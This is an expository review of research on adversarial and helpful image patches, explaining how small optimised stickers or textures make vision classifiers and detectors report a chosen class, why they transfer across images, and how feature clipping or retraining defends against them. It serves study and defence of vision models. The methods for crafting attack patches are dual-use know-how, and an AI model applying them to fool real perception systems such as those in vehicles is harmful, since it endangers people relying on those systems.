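In the small run above, "toaster" was among the top five classes for 6 of the 16 images but came first in only one. In one of these images, "gazelle" got 92% and "toaster" 6%. The toaster picture evidently raised the toaster logit, but the rest of the scene raised another logit more. Because the classifier reports only the highest-scoring class, a patch has to make its chosen class score higher than the classes of everything else in view.

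Unlike an ordinary picture of a toaster, the patch is optimised to make "toaster" score higher than the other 999 classes in real scenes. Each training step measures the log-probability of "toaster" across a batch of scenes and changes the patch to increase it. Following this gradient both raises the toaster logit and lowers the logits of the strongest competing classes. Training also accounts for small sizes and odd angles, at which an ordinary picture may lose the details that the network relies on.

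Brown and colleagues conjecture that the patch works because it is far more "salient" to the network than any real object. Photographs often contain several things, but only one label counts as correct in training, so they suppose that the network learns to find the most salient item. If so, a system that labels each object separately should call the patch a toaster and still name everything else correctly. Brown and colleagues expected this result but did not test for it. Karmon and colleagues soon questioned the conjecture after examining gradients on images with their own patches.

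Brown and colleagues compared the optimised patch with only one picture of one toaster, so they did not find out how well the best of a thousand toaster photographs would do. Searching through photographs for the most effective one would also be optimisation, but among far fewer candidates. The two kinds of patch are also not entirely distinct, because Brown and colleagues write that the optimised one "sometimes resembles the target class". It may contain some of the features that a photograph would have, in a form to which the networks respond more strongly.

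### Small patches that avoid the main object

Karmon and colleagues asked how small a visible patch can be if it doesn't have to be printed. They used a patch of 42 by 42 pixels in images of 299 by 299, or 2% of the area, and placed it near a corner to avoid covering the main object. They tested only one network, Inception v3. Instead of maximising the target's log-probability, they maximised its logit minus the logit of the class that currently scored highest, and found that this converged faster.

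In their first experiment, they computed each patch for one image and one position. About three quarters of these patches made the network report the target class with at least 90% confidence. But moving a patch by one pixel was enough to bring back the original class with high confidence, and a patch worked on another image only if a border of the original photograph was copied with it.

They then made movable patches for 14 target classes, drawing a random photograph from a set of 100 and a random position at every iteration. Brown and colleagues averaged in the same way but also varied the patch's size and angle. The next table compares the two experiments. Karmon and colleagues tested the movable patches on 100 new photographs, always in the bottom right corner. "Unrestricted" patches could use pixel values that no image file can store, which they liken to shining a very bright torch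 into someone's eye.

| Patch | Target class at 90% or more | Target class ranked first | Original class no longer first |
|---|---|---|---|
| One image and position, unrestricted | About 75% | 91% | 98% |
| Movable, unrestricted | 43% | 89% | 100% |
| Movable, valid pixel values | 28% | 74% | 79% |

Only the patches in the last row could appear in a real picture, so that row should be compared with other patches. A patch covering 2% of the image makes the network report the chosen class in 74% of new photographs without touching the main object. This is strong evidence that a patch doesn't need to cover the object.

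Covering the object may still help. When Karmon and colleagues slid the unrestricted patches across whole images, the target class reached 90% confidence at 83% of the positions, compared with 43% of attempts in the corner. They did not separate the effect of hiding the object from the effect of position. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi, 2025) maps in far more detail how a patch's success varies with position.

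The results also depended on the target class. On photographs of bananas, the patch for "baseball" gave its class an average probability of 98%, but the patch for "volcano" averaged only 6%. Karmon and colleagues suggest that a small patch can more easily imitate a class with distinctive local detail, such as a baseball, than one that depends on overall shape. Many of their patches did look like miniature versions of the target class, with fur, eyes or beaks. On some photographs, almost every patch failed. On pictures of academic gowns, even the baseball patch averaged only 18%, and the other 13 patches gave their target classes almost no probability.

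Much of the difference between Karmon and colleagues' 2% patches and Brown and colleagues' 10% patches probably comes from how much variation they had to tolerate. The smaller size doesn't by itself show that Karmon and colleagues had the better method. Their patches always appeared upright and at the same size, were inserted directly into the image file, and worked only on the network they were made for. Brown and colleagues trained theirs for rotation and for sizes from under 1% to 79% of the image, and at least one still worked after being printed and photographed.

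## Patches and textures that help a classifier name an object correctly

A patch that promotes an object's own class is easier to make effective than an adversarial patch, because the object already raises the right logit. Salman and colleagues computed such patches, which they call "unadversarial", for people who control an object but cannot change the classifier that must recognise it. Their examples include a roboticist who wants a landing pad that works better with a commercial drone and a road engineer who wants signs that self-driving cars recognise more easily.

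Salman and colleagues derived the design from the network itself, because people and neural networks tend to rely on different features. Bright yellow paint would be simpler, but choosing it is a guess based on what people notice.

### Training a helpful patch

For a class $c$, the designer looks for the patch $p$ that solves

$$\min_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x \in X_c,\; t}\big[L(A(p, x, t),\, c)\big]$$

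$X_c$ is the set of training images whose true class is $c$, $t$ is a random size, angle and position, and $L$ is the cross-entropy loss. A toaster patch therefore appears only in photographs of toasters. Brown and colleagues used the same objective for their toaster sticker, but with all training images in place of $X_c$.

Each class gets its own patch, and the training is otherwise much the same. The patches start as random noise. Salman and colleagues trained them for 30 passes through the data, although the patches changed little after about ten.

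In training, the patch can land anywhere in the picture, on the object or the background. A real user would stick it to the object, and Salman and colleagues would have preferred to train that way, but most classification datasets don't record where the object is.

### Designing the surface of an object

The second method designs a texture for the whole surface of an object. It needs only a three-dimensional model of the object and some backgrounds, which can be solid colours, but no photographs of the class. At each step, the program picks a random position and orientation for the model, wraps the current texture around it, renders it against a random background, and passes the picture to the classifier.

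To approximate the gradient through the renderer, Salman and colleagues render the object a second time with a texture in which the colour of each point encodes its coordinates. The colours in this second picture show which texture point is visible at each pixel, so the program can build a crude version of the scene by copying each texture colour directly to its pixel. The program gives the classifier the accurate rendering but computes the gradient as if this copying had produced it.

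A texture point with a brightness of 0.8 might lie in shadow and appear at 0.4 in the rendered picture that the classifier receives. The program calculates the gradient as if brightening the texture by 0.1 brightened the picture by 0.1, when the real effect is 0.05. The estimate therefore has the right sign but is twice as large as it should be. The published pseudocode uses only the sign of the gradient to update the texture, so this kind of error often makes no difference.

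### Accuracy on clean and corrupted photographs

Salman and colleagues tested the patches on ImageNet photographs not used in training. To each photograph, they added the patch for its true class at a random position, size and angle. A patch covering 5% of the image raised a pretrained network's accuracy by 26.3 percentage points. Accuracy rose with patch size across the range they tested, from 1% to 45% of the image.

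The researchers also repeated the test under 15 types of corruption, including fog, snow, motion blur and heavy file compression. They corrupted each image after adding the patch, so the patch was degraded as much as the rest of the image. Neither the network nor the patch was trained on these corruptions. The 5% patch still raised accuracy by 31.7 points on average. The gain is probably larger than on clean photographs because corruption leaves more errors to correct.

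Salman and colleagues did not repeat the training to see how much the result varies, because the patches take a long time to compute. But they tested on thousands of images, and a gain of about 30 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Photographs, codes and markers as alternatives

Brown and colleagues compared their toaster patch with a single picture of a toaster. Salman and colleagues looked for a better picture by finding, for each class, the training photograph on which the network had the lowest loss. They pasted a small copy of it into the test images to make sure that optimisation adds something beyond a clear example of the class. A random training photograph did consistently worse than the lowest-loss one.

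Salman and colleagues also gave each ImageNet class its own QR code, pasted the codes into the photographs, corrupted the images, and tried to read the codes with standard software. The codes did much worse than the helpful patches, as might be expected, because a code reader either recovers the message or gets nothing, whereas a blurred patch can still raise the correct class's logit. A system that depends on the code also fails completely if something covers it, but a pretrained classifier can still recognise the object when its patch is covered.

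For the third alternative, Salman and colleagues assigned a fixed pattern of random noise to each class and trained a new network on images containing these patterns. This network was less accurate under every corruption than the ordinary network with optimised patches. The pattern's appearance therefore matters even when a network can learn in advance which class it stands for. An optimised patch uses features the network already responds to strongly, and these evidently survive fog and blur better than arbitrary noise does.

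Roboticists have long used fiducial markers, fixed patterns that serve as reference points for a camera system. AprilTags, a common type, look like simple black-and-white codes. According to the robotics studies that Salman and colleagues cite, these markers work only at short range, become less accurate at oblique viewing angles, and can leave the orientation uncertain. They also require software written to detect them. A helpful patch requires no changes to the network, although its designer needs access to that network or a close substitute.

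### Whether the patch merely carries the answer

These accuracy figures don't show whether the patch helps the classifier recognize the object in the photograph or just acts as a label. The researchers always add the patch for the correct class, so a classifier that ignored the photograph and responded only to the patch would score 100%.

In the NeurIPS 2021 version of their paper, Salman and colleagues pasted patches designed to trigger one class into images of other classes from CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs in ten classes. A ResNet-50 classified the results as the image's class 60.3% of the time, the patch's class 31.2% of the time, and another class 8.5% of the time. When the patch and image agreed, accuracy was 98.93%.

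The objection is partly right. In nearly a third of the images, the patch made the network name the patch's class instead of the object in the photograph, such as calling a dog a ship. This would hardly ever happen if the patch only strengthened evidence already in the photograph, so the patch must carry information about its class. But the network's answer matched the photograph about twice as often as it matched the patch.

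Whether it matters that the pattern works partly as a label depends on the use. The owner of a landing pad wants classifiers to recognize the pad, and loses nothing if the pattern helps by acting as a label. It matters more if patches can end up on the wrong objects, since the classifier in this test answered wrongly about 40% of the time when an object had the wrong patch. The test used ten classes and tiny images, and the results could be quite different on ImageNet or with a larger patch.

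### Why a helpful patch is less dominant than an adversarial one

The conflict test seems at odds with adversarial patches, which routinely override the rest of the scene. Salman and colleagues attribute the difference to the training images. Helpful patches are trained only on images of their own class, so they are never optimized to override an object of another class, whereas adversarial patches are trained to work on images of every class.

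The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits is the probabilities minus the label, so for the target class it is $p_c - 1$, where $p_c$ is that class's probability. Training therefore raises the target logit strongly when $p_c$ is near 0 and the gradient is near −1, but has little effect on it once $p_c$ is near 1.

Suppose only two classes matter, and a patch raises the target class's logit by 4 relative to the other's. Without the patch, the target might trail by 1 on a photograph of that class because the picture is a bit unclear, and by 8 on a photograph of something else.

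| Target's position without the patch | Position after a boost of 4 | Probability of target | Gradient on target logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 behind | 3 ahead | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 8 behind | 4 behind | 0.02 | −0.98 |

On the first photograph, the boost leaves almost no training signal. On the second, it has almost no effect, and the training signal stays near full strength. The patch would need a boost of 11 to reach the same 0.95 there. An adversarial patch trains on many photographs like the second, so its boost keeps growing. A helpful patch trains mostly on photographs like the first, and a boost of only 4 is too small to make the patch's class win on an object whose own class leads by 8.

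This explanation is more complicated if the program uses only the sign of the gradient, as in the published pseudocode, because its steps then don't get smaller as the gradient shrinks. But the sign depends on the total gradient over a batch of images, and the images with large gradients dominate that total. For a helpful patch, these are the hardest examples of its own class, such as a toaster half hidden behind a kettle. They may explain why the patch still won 31.2% of the conflicts. A direct test of the whole explanation would train both kinds of patch on the same network, at the same size, and compare them on the same conflicting images.

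### Simulated vehicles and a landing drone

Salman and colleagues tested their textures in AirSim, a Microsoft simulator with realistic graphics. They designed textures for a warplane, a minibus, a container ship and a trailer truck. They placed each object at five locations in a simulated city and photographed it from 1,000 positions around each location, in clear weather and in bad weather of varying severity.

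The network recognised the redesigned warplane more often than the original in all conditions. The original was dark and hard to see in the simulator, so Salman and colleagues also tried a white version. It did even worse, so visibility alone does not explain the gain. The container ship was a partial exception. The charts accompanying Salman and colleagues' summary of their work show that the ordinary ship did slightly better in light fog and dust, and that the new texture helped only as conditions got worse.

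The paper's main text says the textures were optimised on ResNet-50, but its appendix names ResNet-18 as the test network. If both are correct, the textures also transferred from one network to a smaller one in the same family.

In the drone experiment, a simulated drone looked straight down at a landing pad, and a network estimated the drone's distance from the pad in two horizontal directions rather than predicting a class. Salman and colleagues trained the network on simulated views of an ordinary pad, from a set of 20,000 images. They then kept the network fixed and optimised the pad's surface to reduce the squared error of the estimate. A simple controller used each estimate to set the drone's velocity, moving it until it was over the pad.

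| Conditions | Correct landings, ordinary pad | Correct landings, optimised pad |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 100% | 100% |
| Fog | 60% | 100% |
| Denser fog | 0% | over 70% |

This is the clearest evidence for the method, because the ordinary pad fails completely in conditions where the optimised one usually works. It also shows that the method needs only a loss that depends on the image, not a list of classes. However, both the weather and the camera were simulated.

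### Printed patches on household objects

For a physical test, Salman and colleagues used a toy racing car, a toy warplane, a coffee pot and an eggnog container. They printed the patch for each object's class on an ordinary inkjet printer and taped it to the top of the object. These were the same patches as in the ImageNet test, with no extra training for printers or cameras. They photographed each object with a phone in 18 poses, with and without the patch, and classified the photographs with ResNet-18.

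| Object | Without patch | With patch | Extra photographs correct, of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy racing car | 22% | 83% | 11 |
| Toy warplane | 67% | 83% | 3 |
| Coffee pot | 39% | 56% | 3 |
| Eggnog container | 22% | 44% | 4 |

Across all four objects, the network got 27 of 72 photographs right without patches and 48 with them. More than half of the improvement came from the racing car. The other three objects gained only three or four photographs each, so the exact sizes of those gains mean little, but all four objects improved. The test had no control sticker. A colourful square with no particular design might also have changed some answers, but it seems unlikely to explain the racing car's improvement.

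### Patches optimised on three-dimensional objects

Pestana, Liu and colleagues (2021) developed a similar idea in *Physical world assistive signals for deep neural network classifiers*. They define an "assistive signal" as any change to an image or object that raises the classifier's confidence in the correct class. It may be a patch, a texture or a small perturbation of the whole image.

Pestana and colleagues, too, trained flat patches only on images of the target class, to prevent misuse. A patch that works only on motorbikes cannot easily make a classifier label other things as motorbikes. The conflict test on CIFAR-10 suggests that this precaution reduces the problem without removing it. Training on such a narrow range of images also risks overfitting, so they randomly covered parts of the training images.

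They focused mainly on patches for solid objects. They used a differentiable renderer, a graphics program that supplies gradients as well as pictures. At each step, it rendered 15 views of an object under different lighting, and they adjusted a patch on the object's surface to suit all of them. They used DenseNet121 to compare these three-dimensional patches with flat ones trained on ordinary images, on five objects seen from three viewpoints each.

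| Patch | Views classified correctly, of 15 | Confidence when correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 39% to 88% |
| Flat, trained on images | 7 | 42% to 89% |
| Optimised on the object | 15 | 54% to 97% |

The flat patches did not correct any views. The network had misclassified a traffic sign and an aircraft carrier from every angle, but with the other patches it classified both correctly from every angle.

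The comparison favoured the three-dimensional patches, however. Pestana and colleagues optimised each one for the object they tested it on, but optimised each flat patch for a whole class. The flat patches may also have been weaker because of the photographs used to train them. The team collected 1,000 pictures of vehicles from Flickr and kept only those that another network, Inception v3, already classified correctly. By the arithmetic above, training on such easy photographs does little to strengthen a patch. The comparison is therefore good evidence for optimising on a known object in three dimensions, but weaker evidence that flat patches are useless on solid objects.

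Pestana and colleagues also optimised whole surfaces. When the program could change everything on a plain car model, it added features the model lacked, such as details of the doors. When they left the windows, lights and tyres unchanged, the result looked more like noise. They suggest that the second car already had the features that make a car recognisable, so the optimisation could use less meaningful patterns.

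Pestana and colleagues call the recognisable features "robust designs" and hope manufacturers can learn from them. On a jeep with round headlights and narrow grilles, the optimisation produced rectangular lights and a different grille, like those on some other jeeps. For traffic lights, several networks favoured a black housing over grey or yellow. These preferences may reflect the training photographs more than good design, and the researchers acknowledge that the patterns hint at the training data.

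### A patch that helps one network can harm another

A road engineer cannot know which network each passing car will use, so a helpful pattern is of limited use if it works on only one. Pestana and colleagues made textures for the same car on four networks in turn and tested each texture on all four, from three viewpoints. They conclude that the full textures transfer reasonably well and that lightly optimised partial ones transfer well too. Counting the correct views in their results gives a less favourable picture:

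| Surface of the car | Correct on the network used to design it | Correct on the other three networks |
|---|---|---|
| Full texture | 100% | 47% |
| Partial texture, 10 small steps | 100% | 36% |
| Partial texture, 50 larger steps | 100% | 8% |

Without any new texture, the networks got the car right in 17% of views. The first two kinds of texture therefore helped the other networks somewhat, but the most heavily optimised one reduced their accuracy. Inception v3 recognised the original car from two of the three viewpoints, but from none when the car had a heavily optimised texture made for a different network. The percentages are rough because they come from only one car.

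In *Defensive Patches for Robust Recognition in the Physical World*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2022) found the same problem in a larger test on CIFAR-10. They used Salman and colleagues' method to compute helpful patterns as a border covering a fifth of the picture's area. The table shows the results for a border designed on VGG-16.

| Network | Accuracy without border | Accuracy with border made for VGG-16 |
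|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 92.67% | 99.60% |
| ResNet-50 | 94.65% | 81.07% |
| ShuffleNet-V2 | 92.33% | 66.32% |
| MobileNet-V3 | 93.65% | 69.58% |

Borders designed on each of the other three networks also improved accuracy on their own network and reduced it on all the others. When Wang and colleagues used a single network, their own method reduced the losses but did not prevent them. Some of the loss may come from covering part of the picture, and a test with a plain grey border would have shown how much.

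Wang and colleagues addressed this by training on all four networks in three steps. They first optimised a border with no photograph inside it until a network recognised the class. Next they adapted copies of it to each of the four networks. Finally, they looked for a single border that reproduced the correlations between parts of the image that these copies shared. With this border, all four networks scored between 98.8% and 99.7%, compared with between 73% and 96% when the objective of Salman and colleagues was simply averaged over the same networks. These networks were all used in training, but Wang and colleagues report that adding networks also helped on unseen ones.

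The first stage requires the border to identify the class with no object present, so the border acts more like a label than Salman and colleagues' patches do. This may make it more reliable on the right object, but it would probably also make it more misleading on the wrong one. A conflict test, which pairs each pattern with an object of another class, would show whether it does.

Wang and colleagues also printed borders for three traffic signs on a university campus. They photographed each sign from nine positions, all within a metre, in four conditions: normal, snowy, brightly lit, and with an adversarial patch stuck on. A ResNet classified 51 of the 108 photographs correctly without a border, 46 with Salman and colleagues' design and 75 with the new one. The drop of five photographs is too small to show that Salman and colleagues' design does harm, but it does not support their more encouraging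 results with household objects. The new design's gain of 24 photographs is more substantial.

### Patches for object detectors

A classifier gives one label to a whole picture. An object detector has to find every object, draw a box around it and label it. Detection is closer to what a self-driving car needs. In *Angelic Patches for Improving Third-Party Object Detector Performance*, Si, Li and colleagues (2023) designed patches to help detectors recognize objects. Such a patch could go on a pedestrian's raincoat, for example.

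A detector's loss has two parts, one for the label and one for the position of the box. A helpful patch has to help the detector get both right, while an attacker can make it miss an object by disrupting either one. Si and colleagues computed one patch for each category and placed a copy at the centre of every object in that category, scaled to the object and covering at most a quarter of its box. Unlike Salman and colleagues, they knew where the objects were, because detection datasets include the boxes. When patches overlapped, the program updated each one using only its visible part.

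They tested seven everyday categories, such as people, chairs and bottles, on two detectors, Faster R-CNN and SSD. On images with artificial frost, Faster R-CNN found 27% of the objects without patches, 41% with patches trained on frosted images, and 38% with patches trained only on clear images, so most of the benefit did not depend on knowing the weather in advance. These figures are averages over stricter and looser standards for the position of the box.

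Patches trained on one detector improved another detector's results for only some categories. Si and colleagues then alternated training steps between the two detectors. The resulting patches improved results for all the target categories on three detectors not used in training (FCOS, RetinaNet and YOLOv5). This is better evidence of transfer than the CIFAR-10 results, because the patches helped networks they weren't trained on instead of only harming them less.

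For the physical test, Si and colleagues printed the patches and filmed cups, people, bottles and laptops in four places each, with and without a patch. They report an average gain of 30 percentage points. That figure applies to video frames with artificial frost, and the patches had trained on frost. Averaging their results separately for frosted and clear frames shows where the gain comes from:

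| Detector | Frost, no patch | Frost, patch | Clear, no patch | Clear, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 27% | 56% | 97% | 97% |
| SSD | 15% | 44% | 81% | 88% |

In clear conditions, Faster R-CNN made almost no errors, so the patch had little to correct. In two of the 32 comparisons under these conditions, the patch made detection slightly worse. As with the landing pad, the patch helps most where recognition would otherwise fail.

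Si and colleagues say the patches still need to be tested in real weather, which artificial frost only approximates, and for any effect on the detection of other objects nearby. The patches did not reduce performance on average, but a raincoat that makes its wearer easier to detect would be a poor safety measure if it made the pedestrian beside them harder to detect.

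## Why one fixed pattern works on many images

Brown and colleagues' toaster sticker works in scenes it was not trained on. This is partly because training averages over many scenes. But averaging can only bring out an effect that the scenes share, so most researchers study the networks to learn why the same change affects the classification of so many different images.

### What averaging keeps

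At each training step, the program computes one gradient per scene and averages them. Each scene's gradient $g_i$ consists of a part $g$ that is common to all scenes and a part $e_i$ that is peculiar to that scene. The average over $N$ scenes is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i = g + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i$$

The peculiar parts average to zero over all possible scenes, and their average over $N$ random scenes typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. Suppose that for one pixel of the patch, the common part is 1 and the peculiar part is typically about 10 in either direction. A single scene then gives almost no information about which way to change the pixel. Over 10,000 scenes, the peculiar parts average only about 0.1 in either direction, a tenth of the common part. Because the target class is the same in every scene, the part that remains is whatever consistently raises that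 class.

The arithmetic is exact for one step but only a guide to a whole run, because the gradients change as the pattern changes. It fits well with Karmon and colleagues' experiments, in which patches trained on a single image hardly worked on others, while those trained on 100 photographs usually worked on new ones.

However, averaging the gradients across images can only pick out a part they already have in common. If there were no common part, the gradients would cancel out and the search would find nothing. Whether there is one depends on the network.

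### Directions that belong to a class

Adding a pattern to an image raises or lowers each pixel's value by a set amount. Mathematically, this is a step in a particular direction through the space of all possible images. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) looked for directions associated with a single class.

For each class, researchers moved images to the nearest point where the network was undecided between that class and another. They measured how the boundary between the two classes curves at these points and averaged the results over many images. If the boundary curves towards the images along some direction, a modest step in that direction crosses it.

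They then took a direction for "frog", added it in increasing amounts to randomly chosen CIFAR-10 photographs, and plotted the frog logit. For most photographs the curves had almost the same shape and differed mainly in height. A deer with faint diamond stripes became a "frog", and so did other images with the same stripes. Jetley and colleagues describe the logit as roughly a sum of two functions,

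$$F(x) \approx G(s) + H(x_\perp)$$

where $s$ is the amount of the pattern in the image and $x_\perp$ is everything else about the image. The pattern therefore has about the same effect whatever the picture shows. If it raises "frog" by 5 relative to the other classes, it changes the label of a deer on which "frog" trailed by 3 and of a ship on which it trailed by 4, but not of a car on which it trailed by 7.

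Subtracting the pattern also raised the class's logit, which would not happen if the logit were a weighted sum of the pixels. The network seems to respond more to the presence of the stripes than to which ones are light and which are dark.

Jetley and colleagues also tested whether the network relies on these directions to classify ordinary images. They kept only the parts of each image that lay along a chosen set of directions, then measured accuracy. A fairly small number of strongly curved directions often preserved most of the network's accuracy, while the flattest directions contributed little. Standard adversarial perturbations, including universal ones, lay largely along the same useful directions. Such a direction resembles what other researchers call a non-robust feature, a property that helps predict the label but that a tiny change to the pixels can reverse.

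If the useful and vulnerable directions are the same, discarding some of them should reduce both accuracy and vulnerability. Jetley and colleagues tested this with AlexNet on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They shrank the images and enlarged them again, which removes fine detail. They had computed the perturbations for the original network with DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change that alters an image's label.

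| Width after shrinking | Accuracy on clean images | Labels changed, original perturbation | Labels changed, perturbation × 5 | Labels changed, perturbation × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 227 pixels (no shrinking) | 57.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 pixels | 55.8% | 32.8% | 94.4% | 97.7% |
| 150 pixels | 53.5% | 35.6% | 89.3% | 95.7% |
| 100 pixels | 48.1% | 41.7% | 74.8% | 88.3% |

Accuracy fell, and multiplying the perturbations by ten overcame most of the protection, even though they were still at most about 2% of the size of the shrunken images. Jetley and colleagues conclude that suppressing a network's response to these directions must reduce its accuracy.

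The similar curves and the overlap between useful and vulnerable directions were measured, but the idea that shared directions explain why universal perturbations exist is an inference. It is a small step from the evidence, since moving images along a single direction pushed more and more of them into the target class. Extending the explanation to patches is a bigger step, because a patch replaces one region completely and this study did not measure whether the logit still splits into two separate parts after so large a change.

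### The image as background noise

A stronger claim is that a universal pattern dominates the image underneath it. Brown and colleagues conjectured something similar when they called their patch more salient than real objects. *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2020) gives a way to measure this dominance for perturbations that cover the whole image.

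They ran the network on the image alone, on the perturbation alone, and on the sum of the two. Each run gives 1,000 logits. They then calculated the Pearson correlation coefficient between the logits of the sum and those of the image, and between the logits of the sum and those of the perturbation. The coefficient is 1 if two lists rise and fall in perfect proportion and 0 if they have no linear relation. The image or the perturbation counts as dominant, depending on which has the higher correlation with the sum.

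To check the method, Zhang and colleagues added together 1,000 random pairs of ImageNet photographs and classified the results with VGG19. In 445 cases, the network gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs. The higher correlation identified that photograph in 96% of these cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In the other 555 cases, the label matched neither photograph, and the two correlations were closer together.

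They then computed a universal perturbation for "sea lion", changing each pixel value by at most 10 on a scale of 255. When they added it to a photograph, the resulting logits were almost uncorrelated with the photograph's and much more strongly correlated with the perturbation's. Random noise had the opposite effect, and even when it was fairly strong, the correlation with the photograph's logits was still 0.91. In the network's logits, the photograph acted like noise added to the perturbation, even though a person would see a photograph with some noise on it.

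By contrast, a perturbation computed for a single image produced logits on its own that had little relation to the final result, even though adding it to that image made the network classify the image as "sea lion". Zhang and colleagues conclude that such a perturbation forms features of the target class only together with its image. This is good support for the averaging argument. A search over many images can't rely on the details of one image, as a single-image search can, so it has to find a pattern that produces the target class by itself.

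If the images are only background, it should hardly matter which ones the designer uses. Zhang and colleagues tested this by computing perturbations with four collections of photographs: ImageNet, two collections for object detection and one of scenery. For eight target classes on GoogLeNet, the average success rate on ImageNet test images was between 58.9% and 60.0% for all four collections. So a designer does not need the network's training data, or even pictures of the classes it was trained to classify.

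But plain white images and random noise worked less well as backgrounds than photographs did, which is evidence against taking "noise" literally. The background apparently needs the edges and textures of real pictures, perhaps because training must make the pattern work despite them. A safer conclusion is that one varied collection of photographs works about as well as another.

The dominant features are also specific to each network. The "sea lion" perturbation for VGG16 succeeded on 83% of images on that network but on only 0.01% on ResNet-152, even though the perturbations, viewed closely, contain shapes a little like sea lions.

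Zhang and colleagues' evidence comes from the logits, the last step of the calculation. Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025) studied the layers before the logits in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*. They turned the activity of each layer into proportions and computed its entropy, which is high if many neurons share the activity and low if a few account for most of it. In the early layers of ResNet-50, images with and without a universal perturbation had similar entropy. In the deep layers, the perturbed images had clearly lower entropy, close to that of the perturbation alone. They found similar results in six other networks.

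Low entropy shows that activity is concentrated, but not what the active neurons represent. Sun and colleagues' view that a few features of the perturbation dominate the prediction is therefore an interpretation, although it agrees with the correlations. Based on this view, they fine-tuned the networks to correctly label images that they had altered to have low entropy. The average success rate of the perturbations fell from 79% to 3%, while accuracy on clean images fell by only about two percentage points. If new perturbations computed for the fine-tuned networks also fail, robustness to universal perturbations may reduce accuracy less than Jetley and colleagues' argument suggests. Their argument applies to networks that keep responding to the same features in the same way, and fine-tuning can change how networks respond.

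### How a small region can outweigh the scene

A universal perturbation can alter every pixel, but a patch has only one region to work with. Many convolutional networks make this easier because of how they end. ResNet-50, for example, reduces a standard image to a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each holding a list of numbers called a feature vector, and then averages the 49 vectors. Apart from a constant, the logit of class $c$ is

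$$z_c = \frac{1}{49}\sum_{i,j} w_c \cdot f_{ij}$$

where $f_{ij}$ is the feature vector of a cell and $w_c$ holds the weights of the class. Each cell therefore makes its own contribution to the logit. Suppose a banana fills 20 cells, each contributing 10 to "banana". The total is 200, and the average over 49 cells is about 4.1. A patch that reaches only 4 cells matches this if each contributes 50 to "toaster". Above 50 the patch wins, with 8% of the grid. The average limits how many cells a patch can use, but not how much each one can contribute.

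In a real network, each cell depends on a large region of the image, called its receptive field, rather than on a separate tile. These regions overlap, so a patch can change cells some distance away. The example is most accurate for networks designed to have small receptive fields. *PatchGuard* (2020) points out that to change the label in such a network, an attacker has to create a small region of abnormally high values.

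*Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports the same thing in ordinary networks. Their receptive fields are large, but the pixels near the centre of a field have most of the influence on its cell, so a patch mainly affects the cells near it. The researchers placed patches covering 5% of the image at random positions and compared the norm, or length, of the change each one caused in the feature vectors with the average norm in the clean image. At the patch, this ratio grew as the image passed through ResNet-50, from 1.05 in an early stage to 1.80, 2.98 and finally 3.39 in later ones.

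In the banana example the equivalent ratio is about 12, much higher than 3.39, partly because the example gives the patch only 4 cells and lets it do nothing except promote "toaster". A real patch also affects neighbouring cells and can lower the logit of the true class.

Large norms might be a side effect of the patch rather than the reason it works. To test this, Yu and colleagues inserted a step between the stages of the network that caps the length of each feature vector at a set multiple of the average, without changing its direction. In the example, the strengths add up to 400 over 49 cells, an average of 8.2. With the cap set at that average, the banana's 20 cells contribute 163 and the patch's 4 cells only 33.

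The next table gives the results on ImageNet for patches made with Brown and colleagues' method, with a limit of 1.1 times the average.

| Network | Clean images | Clean images, with clipping | Images with patch | Images with patch, with clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 73.3% | 0.3% | 59.6% |
| Inception v3 | 77.9% | 74.3% | 0.4% | 59.6% |
| MobileNet v2 | 71.6% | 65.5% | 4.7% | 49.5% |

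Yu and colleagues computed new patches for the clipped networks, so the search could have found a pattern that did not depend on large norms, but it mostly failed. This is the strongest evidence for any of the explanations, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and the effect largely disappeared. However, clipping also shrinks the gradients that pass through the patch, which may make a good patch harder to find even if one exists.

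The cases where clipping failed also fit this explanation. In a photograph of chocolate sauce, the patch still triggered its target class after clipping, probably because the sauce has little texture and so produced only weak features of its own. Patches four times as wide as high also withstood clipping slightly better than square ones, as expected if they spread their influence over more cells.

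Clipping also worked against patches made for a single image, although less well: accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 58.3% for universal patches in the same test. Yu and colleagues had not expected their analysis to cover this case and say that it needs more study. The result suggests that large norms explain how a small region can determine the prediction, whether on one image or many. For the same patch to work on many images, the network must also respond to it in much the same way each time.

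### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into squares, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each into a list of numbers called a token. In every layer, each token collects information from all the others as a weighted average. The weights, known as attention, come from applying softmax to scores the network computes from the tokens. The network can base its final answer on an extra class token, which collects information in the same way, instead of on a plain average over the grid.

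A patch in a transformer can therefore gain influence by increasing its weight in the average as well as the size of its contribution. A standard image has 196 squares, and if their scores are equal, each gets about 0.5% of the attention. Raising one score by 5.3 gives that square about as much attention as the other 195 combined, since $e^{5.3}$ is about 200.

In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) compared transformers and convolutional networks of similar size that they had trained in the same way. An adversarial patch on a single square changed the label of 61.5% of images on the transformer DeiT-small and 30.6% on ResNet-50. Ordinary damage such as blur or noise affected the transformer less. With 160 squares damaged, the label changed for 22.1% of images on DeiT-small and 43.4% on ResNet-50. Attention maps suggest this is because the transformer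 gave little attention to damaged squares but a lot to adversarial ones. Gu and colleagues also report that smoothing the attention, so that no single square can get most of it, made the transformers more robust.

Attention maps show where a network attends, but not whether that attention causes the error. Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, tested this more directly by adding a term to the patch's objective that rewards it for attracting the class token's attention. On the transformer ViT-B, accuracy was 85.0% without a patch, 13.5% with an ordinary patch on one square in the corner, and 2.6% with the added term. With a better optimiser, the ordinary patch reduced accuracy to 3.1%, so the added term could improve little on it.

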